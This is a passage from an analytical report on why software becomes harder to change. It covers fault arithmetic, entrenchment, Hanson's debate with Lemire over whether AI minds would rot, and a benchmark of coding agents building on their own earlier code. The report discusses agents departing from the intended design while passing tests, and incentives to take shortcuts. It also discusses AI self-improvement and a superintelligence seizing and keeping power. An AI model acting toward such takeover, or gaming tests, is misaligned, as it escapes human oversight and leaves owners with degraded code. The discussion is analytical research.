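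If each bad repair introduces only one new fault, Brooks's range implies 1.25 to 2 repairs per fault. The extra repairs take considerable work, but they don't make a system impossible to maintain. They would cause rot only if r increased as the system changed.

As dependencies spread, each repair could cause more new faults. Suppose a program has six modules in two separate groups of three, and a repair to one module has a 10% chance of causing a fault in each other module it can reach. It can reach two others, so the average number of new faults per repair, r, is 0.2, and each original fault needs an average of 1.25 repairs. Once links in both directions join the groups, a repair can reach five other modules, so r is 0.5 and each original fault needs 2 repairs. If the program grows to ten modules that can all reach each other, r is 0.9 and each original fault needs 10 repairs. With an eleventh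 module, r reaches 1 and the work never ends. The 10% is invented, and in a real program the chance would vary from link to link and probably fall as the program grew. Even so, a program might seem manageable for years and then deteriorate quickly.

A more careful maintainer would help most in a program that is close to this point. Halving r from 0.9 to 0.45 cuts the number of repairs per fault from 10 to about 1.8, while halving it from 0.2 to 0.1 saves only about a tenth of the repairs. Good tests would help too, since a programmer can fix a new fault with less work before it reaches users. But if r keeps rising as the system grows, an AI system that made half as many mistakes would only delay when the program reaches this point.

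It isn't clear that r keeps rising. Eick and colleagues cite early work by Belady and Lehman, who reported that adding new code to an aged system without introducing faults was nearly impossible. But the fault study by Eick and colleagues found no link between the loss of modularity and faults. A direct test would be to trace new faults to the repairs that caused them and check whether similar repairs caused more faults as the system aged.

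### Early choices that later work rests on

Software could become harder to change even if nobody made mistakes. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt used the term "generative entrenchment" for how much the later features of a system depend on an earlier one. A mutation that alters an early stage of an embryo's development can disturb everything that develops from that stage, so evolution tends to preserve early stages more than late ones. In software, an early decision becomes more entrenched as programmers write more code that relies on it.

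Wimsatt adapted one of Simon's examples to show the effect. Simon imagined a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief who had to guess the whole combination would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes the safe click whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the thief needs only about 50 attempts per dial, or 500 in total.

Now suppose the correct setting of each dial depends on the settings of all the dials before it. The thief can still open the safe in about 500 attempts by working through the dials in order. If the owner then changes the ninth dial, the thief has to find only the tenth again, which takes about 50 attempts. If the owner changes the first dial, the thief has to find the other nine again, which takes about 450. Changing the first dial causes more rework because more dials depend on it, even though every setting had been correct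 and the first dial is no more complicated than the ninth.

Entrenchment can occur without tangled dependencies. For example, in a system of 100 modules where 99 depend only on one foundation module, a change to the foundation can reach all 100, but a change to any other module reaches only that module. Changes can therefore propagate in 199 of the 10,000 ordered pairs of modules, a propagation cost of about 2%. The design looks very modular, and most changes will be easy, but changing an assumption in the foundation could require editing every module.

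Eick and colleagues observe that changes matching the original design tend to be comparatively easy, whereas those that violate it are difficult and can make later changes harder. For example, the switching system assumes that telephones stay in one place, so supporting phones that move would violate its design. Eick and colleagues also admit that it can be difficult to tell a violation of good design principles from an architecture that was unsuitable from the start.

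If entrenchment is important, changing an early assumption should take more work as more code relies on it, however good that code is. We'd have reason to doubt this if teams could replace old foundations about as easily as new ones. Teams can sometimes avoid much of this work by writing an adapter that lets old modules keep using the old interface while new ones use its replacement. But the program then contains both assumptions, and programmers must remember which modules rely on which.

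AI could greatly reduce the work of editing 99 modules if every edit follows the same rule, but it would help less if each module needs a new decision. If the hire shop wanted to give each bicycle several possible due-back times, someone would have to decide which one starts the late fee and which one goes in the text message. An AI system might suggest answers, but the shop would still have to choose.

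### Understanding that leaves with the programmers

Software may also become harder to change because people stop understanding it, even if the program itself stays much the same. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how running the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. By "theory" he meant a practical understanding that lets someone explain how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how a new request resembles something the program already does.

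According to Naur, a program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it. It dies when that team breaks up, although it may still produce useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team can revive the program by rebuilding its theory, but Naur thought it could never do this from documentation alone.

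He supported this with two cases from industry. In one, a team set out to extend another team's compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The new team had the compiler's full code, its documentation and advice from the original programmers, but in several important cases it proposed patches that would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The original programmers saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without this help, additions had made the original structure ineffective. The other case was a large system for monitoring industrial production. Its users had documentation and guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the producer's programmers could easily resolve.

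These cases suggest that documents often leave out something important, but not that they always must. The undergraduate who documented Parnas's abandoned program got it working again without help from its author, though that program may well have been much simpler than a compiler. A better test would compare newcomers with experienced staff on the same changes to the same code. If newcomers with good tests and documents did just as well, lost theory could not explain much of the rise in costs.

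The switching system's records are again ambiguous. Eick and colleagues suggest that strong programming standards may explain why the number of developers who had worked on a module made no difference to its faults. They also mention a separate organisational study that linked decay to events in the history of AT&T and Lucent, which developed the switch. Reorganisations could have dispersed people who understood the system, but they could also have changed how developers divided the work.

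*Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. It uses the term "agentic entropy" for a process in which agents' changes work locally but gradually depart from the intended architecture. In its example, a web application is supposed to send all database requests through one module. A user asks an agent to speed up the product catalogue by keeping copies of frequently used data. The agent puts a database query directly in the code that handles web requests, because this is faster. The application passes its tests and responds more quickly, but it now has a second route to the database.

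The paper also warns that agents may remove ugly code that has a purpose. An old program might contain a delay or a seemingly redundant check because a rare fault occurs without it. If nobody has written down the reason, an agent may remove it and still pass every test. Agents may also produce changes faster than people can review them properly. Reviewers then understand less of the system, so they are less likely to notice the next departure from its design.

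The proposed remedy is to give agents a machine-readable statement of the design, record their plans and actions, and show these to reviewers as a graph. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment, so there is no evidence of how often the process happens or how well the remedy works. The database example is also easy to handle, because an ordinary automated check could forbid direct queries once someone has written the rule. The old delay is harder, because everyone may have forgotten that it needs a rule.

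If Naur was right, an agent that starts each task with no memory of the last has to rebuild the theory of the program every time. It may do this much faster than a new human team, or keep notes far more detailed than most people's. But some of the theory may never have been written in the code or the notes, such as a customer's spoken explanation of why an odd exception mattered. An AI system would need to have access to such knowledge when people created it, or ask someone who still had it.

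### Shortcuts whose cost falls on others

Programmers sometimes make code worse even though they understand it well. Suppose a shortcut saves a programmer two days now but adds half a day to each of the next ten changes. The software's owner loses three days of work overall. But a programmer who makes only two of those changes before moving to another job saves one day overall. A manager whose bonus depends on the next release may have similar reasons to approve the shortcut.

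Shortcuts can also be sensible for the owner. If there is more than a 60% chance that the company will abandon the program before anyone makes those ten changes, the expected extra work later is less than the two days saved. The owner will regret the shortcut if the program succeeds, but that doesn't mean it was a bad decision. Successful old systems probably contain many such shortcuts.

Eick and colleagues use the word "kludge" for a change that developers know they could have made more elegantly or efficiently. The switching system's developers often used the word themselves when recording such changes, so at least some of the damage was deliberate, and better understanding alone would not have prevented it. If incentives explain much of the rot, it should be worse in code written shortly before deadlines or by people who expected to leave soon than in code written by equally experienced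 programmers who had plenty of time and would have to maintain it themselves.

An AI agent has no career, but developers can still give it the same incentives. If they judge or train it only on whether its current change passes the tests, it gains nothing from making the next change easier. They could instead judge it on a long sequence of changes, but this would take longer, and they would have to guess what kinds of change to include. An owner in a hurry could also tell the agent to take the shortcut.

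### Which causes AI might remove

In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks divided the difficulties of programming into essential and accidental ones. Essential complexity comes from the problem itself. A payroll program has to be complicated because tax law is complicated. Accidental complexity comes from how people produce software, such as with a clumsy programming language or slow tools. Brooks argued that removing all the accidental work could not make programmers ten times as productive unless that work took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. If it took up half, removing it would only double their productivity.

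Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental work does not separate the causes of rot that AI could remove from those it could not. Essential work is work that the problem requires, whoever or whatever does it, and an AI system might do it much faster than a person. It is more useful to ask whether a cause depends on the limitations of people and their organisations, or would remain if an excellent maintainer did all the work.

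Eick and colleagues list eight example causes of decay. The division below is this report's own analysis of their list, and the placement of several causes is debatable.

| Cause listed by Eick and colleagues | Likely source | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture that does not support the changes needed | Structure and unforeseen demands | Only so far as it predicts demands better or makes restructuring cheap |
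| Violations of the original design principles | Doubtful | It could avoid careless violations, but not demands that contradict the design |
| Imprecise requirements | Doubtful | It could ask better questions, but users may not yet know what they want |
| Time pressure | Doubtful | It could work faster, but owners might respond by asking for more |
| Inadequate programming tools | Human limits | Probably, by building or improving the tools |
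| Low morale, high turnover and poor communication | Human limits | Mostly, though several agents would still have to coordinate |
| Differences in programmers' ability | Human limits | Largely, if equally capable systems did all the work |
| Inadequate processes for managing changes | Human limits | Probably, and ordinary version-control software already helps |

Violations of design principles are the hardest to classify. A programmer who does not know that all database requests must go through one module may break the rule by accident, and better understanding would prevent this. But to add mobile phones to a switch designed for fixed ones, even a programmer who understood the design perfectly would have to break or replace one of its assumptions. Both might appear in the records as changes that touched many files.

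Imprecise requirements are partly a failure of communication. Eick and colleagues say such requirements can prevent programmers from writing crisp code and lead to too many changes. An AI system could notice ambiguities and quickly build several versions for users to try. But people often discover what they want only after using a program for some time, and their business may change in the meantime.

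AI could still face time pressure even if it programs faster than people, because competition between companies creates deadlines. A company whose AI can make a change in an hour may want twenty changes by the evening. The time left for restructuring depends on how owners choose to use the extra speed.

Some of the human limits could also return in another form. Eick and colleagues worry about programmers who cannot understand or change delicate code written by more skilled programmers. An owner who saves money by giving routine maintenance to a weaker AI model could create the same problem. Agents that work on the same files at the same time would need a way to reconcile their changes, as people do.

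Four of the eight causes come mainly from human limits. Eick and colleagues offer the causes as examples and do not estimate how much damage each one does, so this count doesn't show how much rot AI could remove. In their separate list of seven risk factors, only two, organisational upheaval and inexperienced developers, are mainly about people. The other five are a program's size, age, inherent complexity, use of code written for another system, and number of requirements. An AI maintainer would inherit all five with an old system, and might add to its size and requirements faster than people did.

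## The argument over whether AI minds would rot

Robin Hanson argues that an AI that maintains software would eventually rot too, because a mind that keeps learning also keeps adapting. In *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes that systems that adapt to contexts tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones.

### Hanson's argument

The argument has four premises. First, many kinds of system lose flexibility as they adapt, including software, product designs, firms, and human and animal brains. Second, this happens because of how their parts fit together, not because the parts wear out. Third, nobody knows an easy way to prevent it. Fourth, an advanced AI would be a system of the same kind. If all this is right, an AI that kept adapting would become harder and harder to adapt, until a younger system could do its job better.

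Hanson wrote software for nine years and thinks he understands rot best there. In *Rot*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the philosopher Agnes Callard, he explains that new hardware or a new feature usually requires matching changes in several parts of a program. Those parts then have to stay matched, so anyone who later changes one must change the others too.

Hanson also describes this in terms of architecture and content, a distinction he treats as a matter of degree. An architecture becomes harder to change the bigger it is and the more content people fit to it. In the bicycle-hire program, allowing several due-back times would have meant checking three modules in the first year. If the shop kept adding modules that assumed a single time, the same change might later mean checking fifty.

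Hanson (2016) applied the idea to minds in *The Age of Em*, a book about brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular person's brain, with the same connections. It would have that person's habits of mind, but its owner could copy it or run it faster. Hanson predicts that ems would become inflexible with experience, and that within a few subjective centuries they could no longer compete with younger ems and would have to retire. A subjective century is a hundred years as the em experiences them, so an em running at a thousand times human speed would live through three in under four months.

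Hanson has since extended the argument to other artificial minds. Some people imagine a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that improves itself indefinitely, keeps its values, and rules forever. Hanson expects that they have not thought enough about rot, and warns that artificial systems that don't rot may take much more time and money to build than people anticipate. This is a weaker claim than saying such a mind is impossible.

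### Brains, firms and other systems

The pattern would be more persuasive if it had the same cause everywhere. As people age, they know more but find unfamiliar kinds of problems harder. Lemire, a computer scientist, points out that their brains also lose neurons and important hormones, the connections between neurons degrade, and inflammation may set in. An AI would suffer none of this physical damage. He adds that people who can already make a living from what they know have less reason to learn something new.

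Hanson told Callard that software loses flexibility without any physical damage, so a brain may well do so for a similar reason, as learning creates more interconnections. But this doesn't tell us how much of people's loss of flexibility comes from learning and how much from physical ageing, because anyone with sixty years of experience also has a brain at least sixty years old. A brain emulation (em) could help separate the two causes, since it would gain experience without physically ageing, but nobody can make one yet.

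Even in Hanson's scenario, ems lose flexibility slowly. He expects them to be most productive at a subjective age of 50 or more, when people have usually been getting worse at unfamiliar problems for decades. An em's experience would therefore have to outweigh its loss of flexibility for a long time.

Firms provide weaker evidence. Hanson observes that old firms grow more slowly than young ones and accumulate rules, and that their departments come to rely on how the others work. But a firm may also grow slowly because it has already sold to most of its likely customers. In a later interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), he says that half the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, weren't in it twenty years ago. Some of the companies they replaced were probably healthy and left because other firms bought them.

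Callard raised the case of universities, which are among the oldest institutions. She thought their bureaucracy had started to multiply only around 1970. Hanson answered that organisations without strong competitors can get worse at what they do and still survive. That's plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test, because whether an institution survives then doesn't show whether it rotted. Callard suggested measuring rot by the ratio of bureaucracy to faculty. This measure doesn't depend on survival, but a university with more administrators isn't necessarily harder to change.

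Hanson also names some exceptions. Languages don't seem to rot, perhaps because few of their parts have to match each other. Software libraries that handle matrices, which are grids of numbers, still work after decades because mathematicians haven't changed what a matrix is. Given these exceptions, rot should appear where many parts must match and the demands on them keep changing. An AI mind would face changing demands, but its parts might not have to match in the way a program's do.

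Hanson thinks brains rot more slowly than ordinary software. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, he describes them as densely connected and less modular than artificial code. *Why Age of Em Will Happen* attributes the difference in rot to programmers' reliance on modules, which makes software smaller and quicker to build but also quicker to rot. It describes brain software as better integrated and more abstract. Yet Hanson told Callard that a program without modules would rot faster.

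These remarks are consistent if the real protection against rot is good abstraction, meaning general structures that already cover many cases. Modules might be an easier substitute that works for a while. In that case, losing modularity isn't the root cause of rot, and an AI better than people at finding abstractions would rot more slowly.

The rate of rot matters a great deal. Hanson expects an em, or emulated human brain, to last a few centuries. Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, an account of the 2025 interview, reports his view that very few software systems last 40 to 50 years without a complete restart. If brains and programs differ this much, an AI with another design might last a much shorter or longer time than either.

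### Whether anyone can prevent or repair it

Callard asked why programmers who have to change two parts don't make the parts independent of each other as they do so. Hanson called this "a deep question" and said he didn't have a good answer, although anyone who writes a lot of software finds it intuitively clear that such changes leave parts relying on each other. This is a serious gap in the argument, because whether AI could prevent rot depends largely on the answer.

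Some matching between modules is avoidable. Two modules in the bicycle-hire program had to match in how they handled hotel guests only because a programmer copied the rule instead of moving it. But some new demands, such as allowing several due-back times, create this work however neatly the programmers wrote the modules. Hanson's argument depends on such demands being common. Yet nearly all change requests for the telephone switch touched a single file, though whole features may have touched many more.

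Hanson says one way to avoid rot is to find a more general structure that covers both the old demands and the new ones, but this is hard and people typically don't bother to search for it. An AI might search with much less effort, so the premise that prevention takes a lot of effort may apply only to human programmers. But generality can have drawbacks for any designer. Callard remembered a laptop whose battery she could swap in a coffee shop. Apple later built the battery in, which made its computers smaller. Owners who face strong competition may likewise choose a design that works better today over one that is easier to change.

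People similarly disagree about repair. Hanson told Callard that programmers can refactor a system repeatedly, but that refactoring becomes less effective. He gave no evidence, though the claim would make sense if refactoring tidies the large-scale structure and leaves most of the code unchanged.

Andre Vellino, in a comment on Lemire's essay, described software rot at Nortel, which made telephone switches. Programmers there often wrote a new feature by copying a colleague's and modifying the parts they understood. The software became more brittle as it grew. Nortel did a lot of refactoring in response, but one director compared the work to changing the wheels on a moving tractor-trailer. Vellino concluded that Hanson was right about systems that aren't modular or flexible, but he expected really smart software to avoid or solve the problem.

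Rafal Smigrodzki made a more specific case for repair in a mailing-list exchange with Hanson. He argued that brains organise themselves from a fairly small number of principles, and that ems would have complete access to the state of every simulated cell. An em could therefore keep its most important memories and attitudes and "flush away cruft". In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that nobody knows whether brains are more modular than typical software or rely on only a few principles. He compared such a repair to extracting a general financial program from dozens of old ones, using only the machine-readable version of each.

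Neuroscience could in principle settle that disagreement, but only for brains. People who design an AI from scratch could try to keep its memories separate from its reasoning. Today's neural networks mostly store both in the same weights, and only experiments can show whether further training makes those weights harder to change.

### Linux and the meaning of architecture

Lemire's main counterexamples are programs that have thrived through decades of heavy changes. Torvalds wrote Linux for PCs with Intel's 386 processor, and it now runs on phones, routers and supercomputers. Apache, which delivers web pages, has had so many patches that its name is a play on "a patched server". Lemire argues that if old software grew inflexible, every start-up would have to spend millions of dollars rewriting programs like these before using them.

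Lemire credits modularity and abstraction. If a phone makes no sound, the fault is probably in a sound driver of a few thousand lines, so nobody has to search all 20 million lines of Linux. A program that plays songs doesn't need to know how the sound chip works. He thinks brains are organised similarly, since a stroke may blind someone but leave them able to walk. He sees no reason an AI could not be immortal for practical purposes, and expects older AIs to be better than younger ones at most things.

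One of Lemire's readers replied that Linux has become less flexible. In the early days, programmers could just change an interface, but now hundreds of drivers and thousands of programmers rely on the old one. Lemire answered that his inexperienced students had written modules for Linux, and that keeping old interfaces is a choice. Lemire mostly meant that Linux can do more, while his reader was talking about how easy it is to change, which is what rot concerns. The students' modules are better evidence for Lemire, but in Hanson's terms they are content.

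Hanson's main reply is that systems like Linux and Apache grew old and large because they kept their core architecture. People keep building on an architecture that suits a stable problem, since a competitor would have to start from scratch. They mostly have to start again when a new environment needs a different architecture. He thinks this is why some companies are replacing Oracle's database, which Lemire agrees was not designed to run on thousands of servers. Lemire blames many fresh starts on programmers who find writing code more fun than reading it, but Hanson says people start again far too often for this to be the whole explanation.

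Hanson's reply could easily become true by definition. If architecture is whatever is hard to change, then anything Linux's developers changed easily was content, and any project that had to start again must have needed a new architecture. Linux's original code, for example, presumably relied on the 386 processor in many places, which sounds like architecture, yet developers later made Linux run on other processors. Hanson could say that this reliance was never part of the core, but he would need a reason other than the fact that developers managed to change it.

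To test Hanson's theory fairly, researchers could take an old version of a system, list its main assumptions and count how many files rely on each. Only then would they find out which assumptions later versions dropped and how many hours this took. If the theory is right, dropping an assumption takes more work the more files rely on it. If teams dropped widespread assumptions about as easily as rare ones, that would be evidence against the theory. Oracle would need a further comparison, because a database designed for one machine might be hard to spread across thousands even when it was new and small. That difficulty would come from a design poorly suited to the task, and would be rot only if the change had become harder as more code came to rely on the design.

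Lemire also argues that if Hanson is right, researchers should be able to measure a "software age". A program could take only so many modifications, and heavily developed programs would age faster than those that people seldom change. He believes the opposite is true. But Hanson's argument doesn't depend on a fixed limit, because each change might make the next a little harder. Comparing heavily developed programs with seldom-changed ones isn't a fair test either, since developers are drawn to programs that are already good.

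Several measures from earlier studies could serve as a rough software age, such as propagation cost or the yearly rise in difficulty that Graves and Mockus estimated for the telephone switch. A better measure would be how much work a given maintainer needs to make the same changes to successive versions of a program. People would remember the task after their first attempt, but a coding agent can start every attempt with no memory of the others. The result would be the program's age for that agent, but people might find different things hard.

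### Species that stay adaptable

Hanson grants one clear exception to his rule. Some generalist species, which can live in many environments, seem to have kept their ability to adapt over very long periods. In the Minds Almost Meeting conversation, he imagines a generalist beetle whose descendants settle in a desert. They become better suited to the desert, but they would adapt to a jungle less easily than the original beetles. Specialists like these desert beetles tend to leave fewer descendant species.

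Hanson reasons that if all species lost adaptability at similar rates, life as a whole would have become less able to cope with change and would eventually die out, or else all living things would descend from species that had stayed unchanged in a few stable places. He sees no sign of either.

One explanation is that evolution has produced powerful design principles that people don't know. But Hanson asks why, in that case, individual organisms still age. He thinks it more likely that preventing rot always takes a lot of resources, and that surviving lineages have continually spent them. Lineages that did not may have outcompeted others for a while before they died out.

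Ageing is weak evidence for this. As Hanson mentions, most animals die of something other than old age, such as predators. Genes that kept such an animal fit for centuries would seldom benefit it, so evolution might not favour them even if they had almost no drawbacks. Much of ageing also comes from damage to cells, which has no equivalent in software. Generalist species may last simply because they tolerate many climates, and so can survive a change of climate without altering their design. Their survival therefore does not show that their design is easy to alter.

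Evolution does involve heavy losses. If a population of fish is stable and each pair produces 10,000 eggs, on average only two of the offspring survive to replace their parents. These losses allow selection to remove a great many harmful variations. An AI developer could do something similar by making many altered copies of a system, testing them and keeping only the best. Copying a program takes few resources, but finding out which copies would still be adaptable in ten years could take a great many.

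### Individuals and lineages

Every beetle in a generalist species dies, and only the design is passed on, with slight changes in each generation. A species that stays adaptable for millions of years is therefore poor evidence that a single mind could stay adaptable for a thousand years, though it is better evidence that a succession of minds could.

In software, it can be hard to say which of these has happened. Ben Babcock, another of Lemire's readers, suggested that a growing AI would become a Ship of Theseus, the ship in an old puzzle whose planks are replaced one by one until none of the originals is left. Lemire replied that most of the code he had kept up to date for many years had been rewritten repeatedly. Whether to call the result one system or several is partly a matter of definition. For rot, it matters more whether every new part has to fit the old architecture, because then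 the owners could replace every line and still be stuck with the original assumptions. According to Scalable Path, Hanson accepts that piecemeal replacement works but thinks it only delays the inevitable. That claim is hard to test without some idea of how long the delay could be.

In the em economy of Hanson's book, old ems retire and people replace them with new ones made from scans of young humans, who are better able to learn. Short-lived copies called spurs do most of the work. Each is copied from an em at the start of a working day and retires or ends that same day. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from their tasks. They have no time to rot because they gain so little experience.

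Copying also reduces the training time per successor. If one em takes a year to learn a job and its owner then makes a million copies, the training comes to about half a minute per worker, so the owner could replace them all often. This would help much less with a mind valued for what it alone knows, such as one that had spent decades on a single unusual system.

### What backups preserve

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything people can do with their minds, could keep an institution's values stable for an extremely long time. People could store whole emulated minds, or specially designed AGI minds, and later ask them about new choices. The paper argues that digital error correction would make mistakes in the stored information extremely unlikely, even over millions or billions of years.

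Error correction works by storing spare information. A simple method keeps three copies of every bit and regularly resets any copy that disagrees with the other two. Suppose each copy has a probability p of flipping between checks, independently of the others. This method fails only if at least two of the three flip, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 1,000, the probability of failure is about 3 in a million. With seven copies, at least four must flip to cause a failure, and the probability falls to about 1 in 29 billion. Engineers have more efficient methods, but they all depend on errors not hitting many copies, or much of the spare information, at once.

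Error correction protects against accidental changes, but rot comes from changes maintainers make on purpose. It would perfectly preserve the bicycle-hire program's check for the letter H. A participant in the forum discussion *The Control Problem* objects more generally that AI safety researchers often attribute a "magical quality" to error correction, as if it worked at every level of a system's operation.

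A backup can preserve an earlier, more flexible mind. In Hanson's scenario, ems can afford to save an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes, or more than ten million copies in a subjective century. He still expects ems to retire. An old em could go back to its copy from age 20, but that copy would know nothing of what came later. If it learned it all, it would presumably become just as inflexible.

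Hindsight could improve this trade. If the bicycle shop went back to the first version of its program, its programmers, who now know about the hotel guests and the cycling club, could put the rule about who pays in one module. A restored mind could similarly skip lessons that had proved useless. But someone would have to identify those lessons, and the mind would need time to learn the rest.

Stored minds that only answer questions would avoid rot, because the stored copy never changes. An institution could wake a copy, describe a new problem, record its judgement and then delete the copy. But a mind stored in 2100 would need a very long briefing before it could judge the problems of 3100, and if the briefing changed its values, the mind would no longer give the judgement the institution wanted.

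Finnveden and colleagues discuss the stability of goals separately from the preservation of information. If an AI kept its goals in a file apart from everything else it had learned, its owners could replace an inflexible mind with a fresh one and give it the old file. If its goals were spread throughout what it had learned, a fresh start might lose them. So a lineage of AI systems could stay adaptable for a very long time without preserving the first one's goals.

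### What rot would do to rapid self-improvement

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed with Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchange, most of it from 2008. Hanson pointed to Douglas Engelbart, whose team developed the computer mouse and set out to use its own tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, usually from a large community. Yudkowsky put more weight on how advantages accumulate and on "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes a resource for its own work or a new structure. He thought this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not.

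An AI that redesigned its own architecture would be highly recursive in this sense. It would also challenge Hanson's view of rot, because it could edit the part of its mind that had been hardest to change. But access to the code is not enough to prevent rot. IBM's programmers could edit any part of OS/360, and it still became harder to work on.

An AI might not have to modify the copy of itself that was running. It could keep running while it rebuilt another copy, and switch over only after the new one had passed its tests. Hanson is sceptical of complete rewrites of ordinary software because the live system keeps changing and the new one lags behind. An AI that kept learning during the rebuild would have a similar problem, since it would have to transfer everything it had learned since the rebuild began.

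*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage from Hanson's *The Age of Em* that gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could overtake the rest of the world within days to months. Rot is not among them, and two of the reasons may weaken an argument based on rot. Hanson says that high-level architecture has mattered only modestly to the performance of AI systems, and that in brains it matters less than "a mass of capable detail". If so, an AI stuck with an old architecture might not be at much of a disadvantage. Perhaps architecture matters little in stable conditions and much more when conditions change, but a takeover within months would leave little time for such change.

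If rot is real, its effect on self-improvement depends on how fast it builds up. Suppose an AI's first improvement to itself takes a month, and each improvement makes it 10% faster at the next. Without rot, each improvement would take 1/1.10 times as long as the last, and all of them together would take less than 11 months, however many there were. Now suppose each improvement also tangles the code, so that the next takes 5% more work. Each then takes 1.05/1.10 times as long as the last, and the limit doubles to 22 months, so rot slows the improvements but doesn't prevent them. If each improvement instead adds 15% to the work, each takes longer than the last, and the fiftieth takes almost nine months. In practice, an AI would probably run out of improvements to make with or without rot, as Hanson expects.

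The AI might escape this slowdown by rebuilding itself after every ten improvements, if it could remove the tangles without losing speed. Ten improvements make it about 2.6 times as fast. If each rebuild takes the same amount of work, each round of improvement and rebuilding takes less than 40% as long as the last, and rot again only delays progress. But a larger system may take more work to rebuild. If this work tripled each time, the AI's gains in speed would not keep up, and rot would become closer to a limit on progress.

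If rot depends on the number of changes and not on time, a faster AI would also cause it faster. Suppose comparable changes become 20% harder with each year's worth of changes, as Graves and Mockus estimated for the telephone switch. An AI that made a year's worth of changes every month would find comparable changes nearly nine times as hard after twelve months.

Rot might also have little effect on who ends up in control. An AI that gained a decisive lead after a few changes would have had little chance to rot. Hanson's ems retire because younger ems outcompete them, and an AI without rivals would not face that pressure. As he told Callard, government agencies can survive for a long time without performing well, and a world government worried about decay might forbid further change. An inflexible superintelligence could likewise stay in power, at least until it faced a problem it could solve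 only by changing.

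## Experiments on AI agents that maintain their own code

A coding agent can start each attempt with no memory of the last, so researchers can compare its work on the same task in two versions of a program with different histories. Most tests of coding agents don't make this comparison. In SWE-bench, a common one, an agent receives a real project and a description of a problem that the project's developers once fixed. Hidden tests check the agent's change. The researchers then discard it, and the next task starts from code that developers wrote. An agent could therefore leave every program messy without lowering its score, because no later task builds on its changes.

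Some newer benchmarks let an agent's changes accumulate over a sequence of tasks. If an agent solves half of the first tasks in these sequences but only a third of the fifth tasks, a single run through each sequence can't show whether the agent's earlier changes made the fifth tasks harder or those tasks were harder to begin with.

### One task, two histories

Pan and colleagues tested how an agent's own earlier changes affect its later work. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three tasks, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third tasks once in code that contains the developers' versions of the earlier changes, and once in code that contains its own. The instructions, model, limits and hidden tests stay the same. Each task begins in a new session, so the agent inherits only the code.

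This works only if the earlier tests remain valid throughout a sequence. The researchers therefore applied the developers' changes in order and kept only sequences in which the earlier tests still passed, apart from a few tests that a developer had deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in the agent's version, the agent's code caused the failure. The tasks are small, and the median change by developers altered 17 lines in one file.

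Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The tests produced 1,996 pairs of attempts at later tasks. The last two columns below give the agent's success rate on its own history minus its success rate on the developers' history, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Pairs compared | Number | New task solved | New task solved and earlier tests pass |
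|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Agent's starting code fails an earlier test | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Agent's starting code passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| The same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

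With all ten combinations of system and model, agents solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own earlier code, a result unlikely to be due to chance. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, agents scored only 1.8 points higher in the run that kept their own history. They scored 4.0 points lower in that run on the second task and 7.2 points lower on the third. No combination solved every task and kept every earlier test passing in more than 24% of its sequences.

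On the 325 tasks that agents completed on both histories without breaking earlier work, they typically used only about 3% more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) on their own history. Working on their own history affected whether agents succeeded much more than how many tokens they used when they did.

Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed an earlier test. From these, agents ended with all tests passing only 1.9% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the same tasks on the developers' history. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts an inherited failure against an agent until the agent repairs it. Agents weren't asked to repair these failures and couldn't see the tests that would have revealed them. But agents also solved fewer of the new tasks, which the scoring rule doesn't explain.

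Inherited test failures more often involved features that had never worked than features the agents had broken. At the second task, the starting code fails an earlier test whenever the agent failed the first task, and agents solved only about 43% of first tasks on average. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. Another 26% involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, and some of these may have been reasonable choices that differed from the developers'. Much of what the agents left behind was therefore unfinished work, which is a serious problem for an owner but is different from code becoming harder to change.

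### How one mistake became two

One of the failures occurred in python_unidiff, a library that reads lists of the changes between two versions of a file. Claude Code, running the DeepSeek model, had to add a function that would accept such a list as text. The developers had wrapped the text so that the rest of the library could read it like an open file. The agent instead split the text into lines with a standard command that removes the invisible characters at the end of each line. Its version failed the tests, which were hidden from the agent, so the mistake stayed in the code.

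The next task was to let another part of the library accept text directly. When the agent started from the developers' code, it wrapped the text so that it could be read like a file, and it passed. When it started from its own code, it copied the method it had used before, so it failed for the same reason and left the library with two places to correct.

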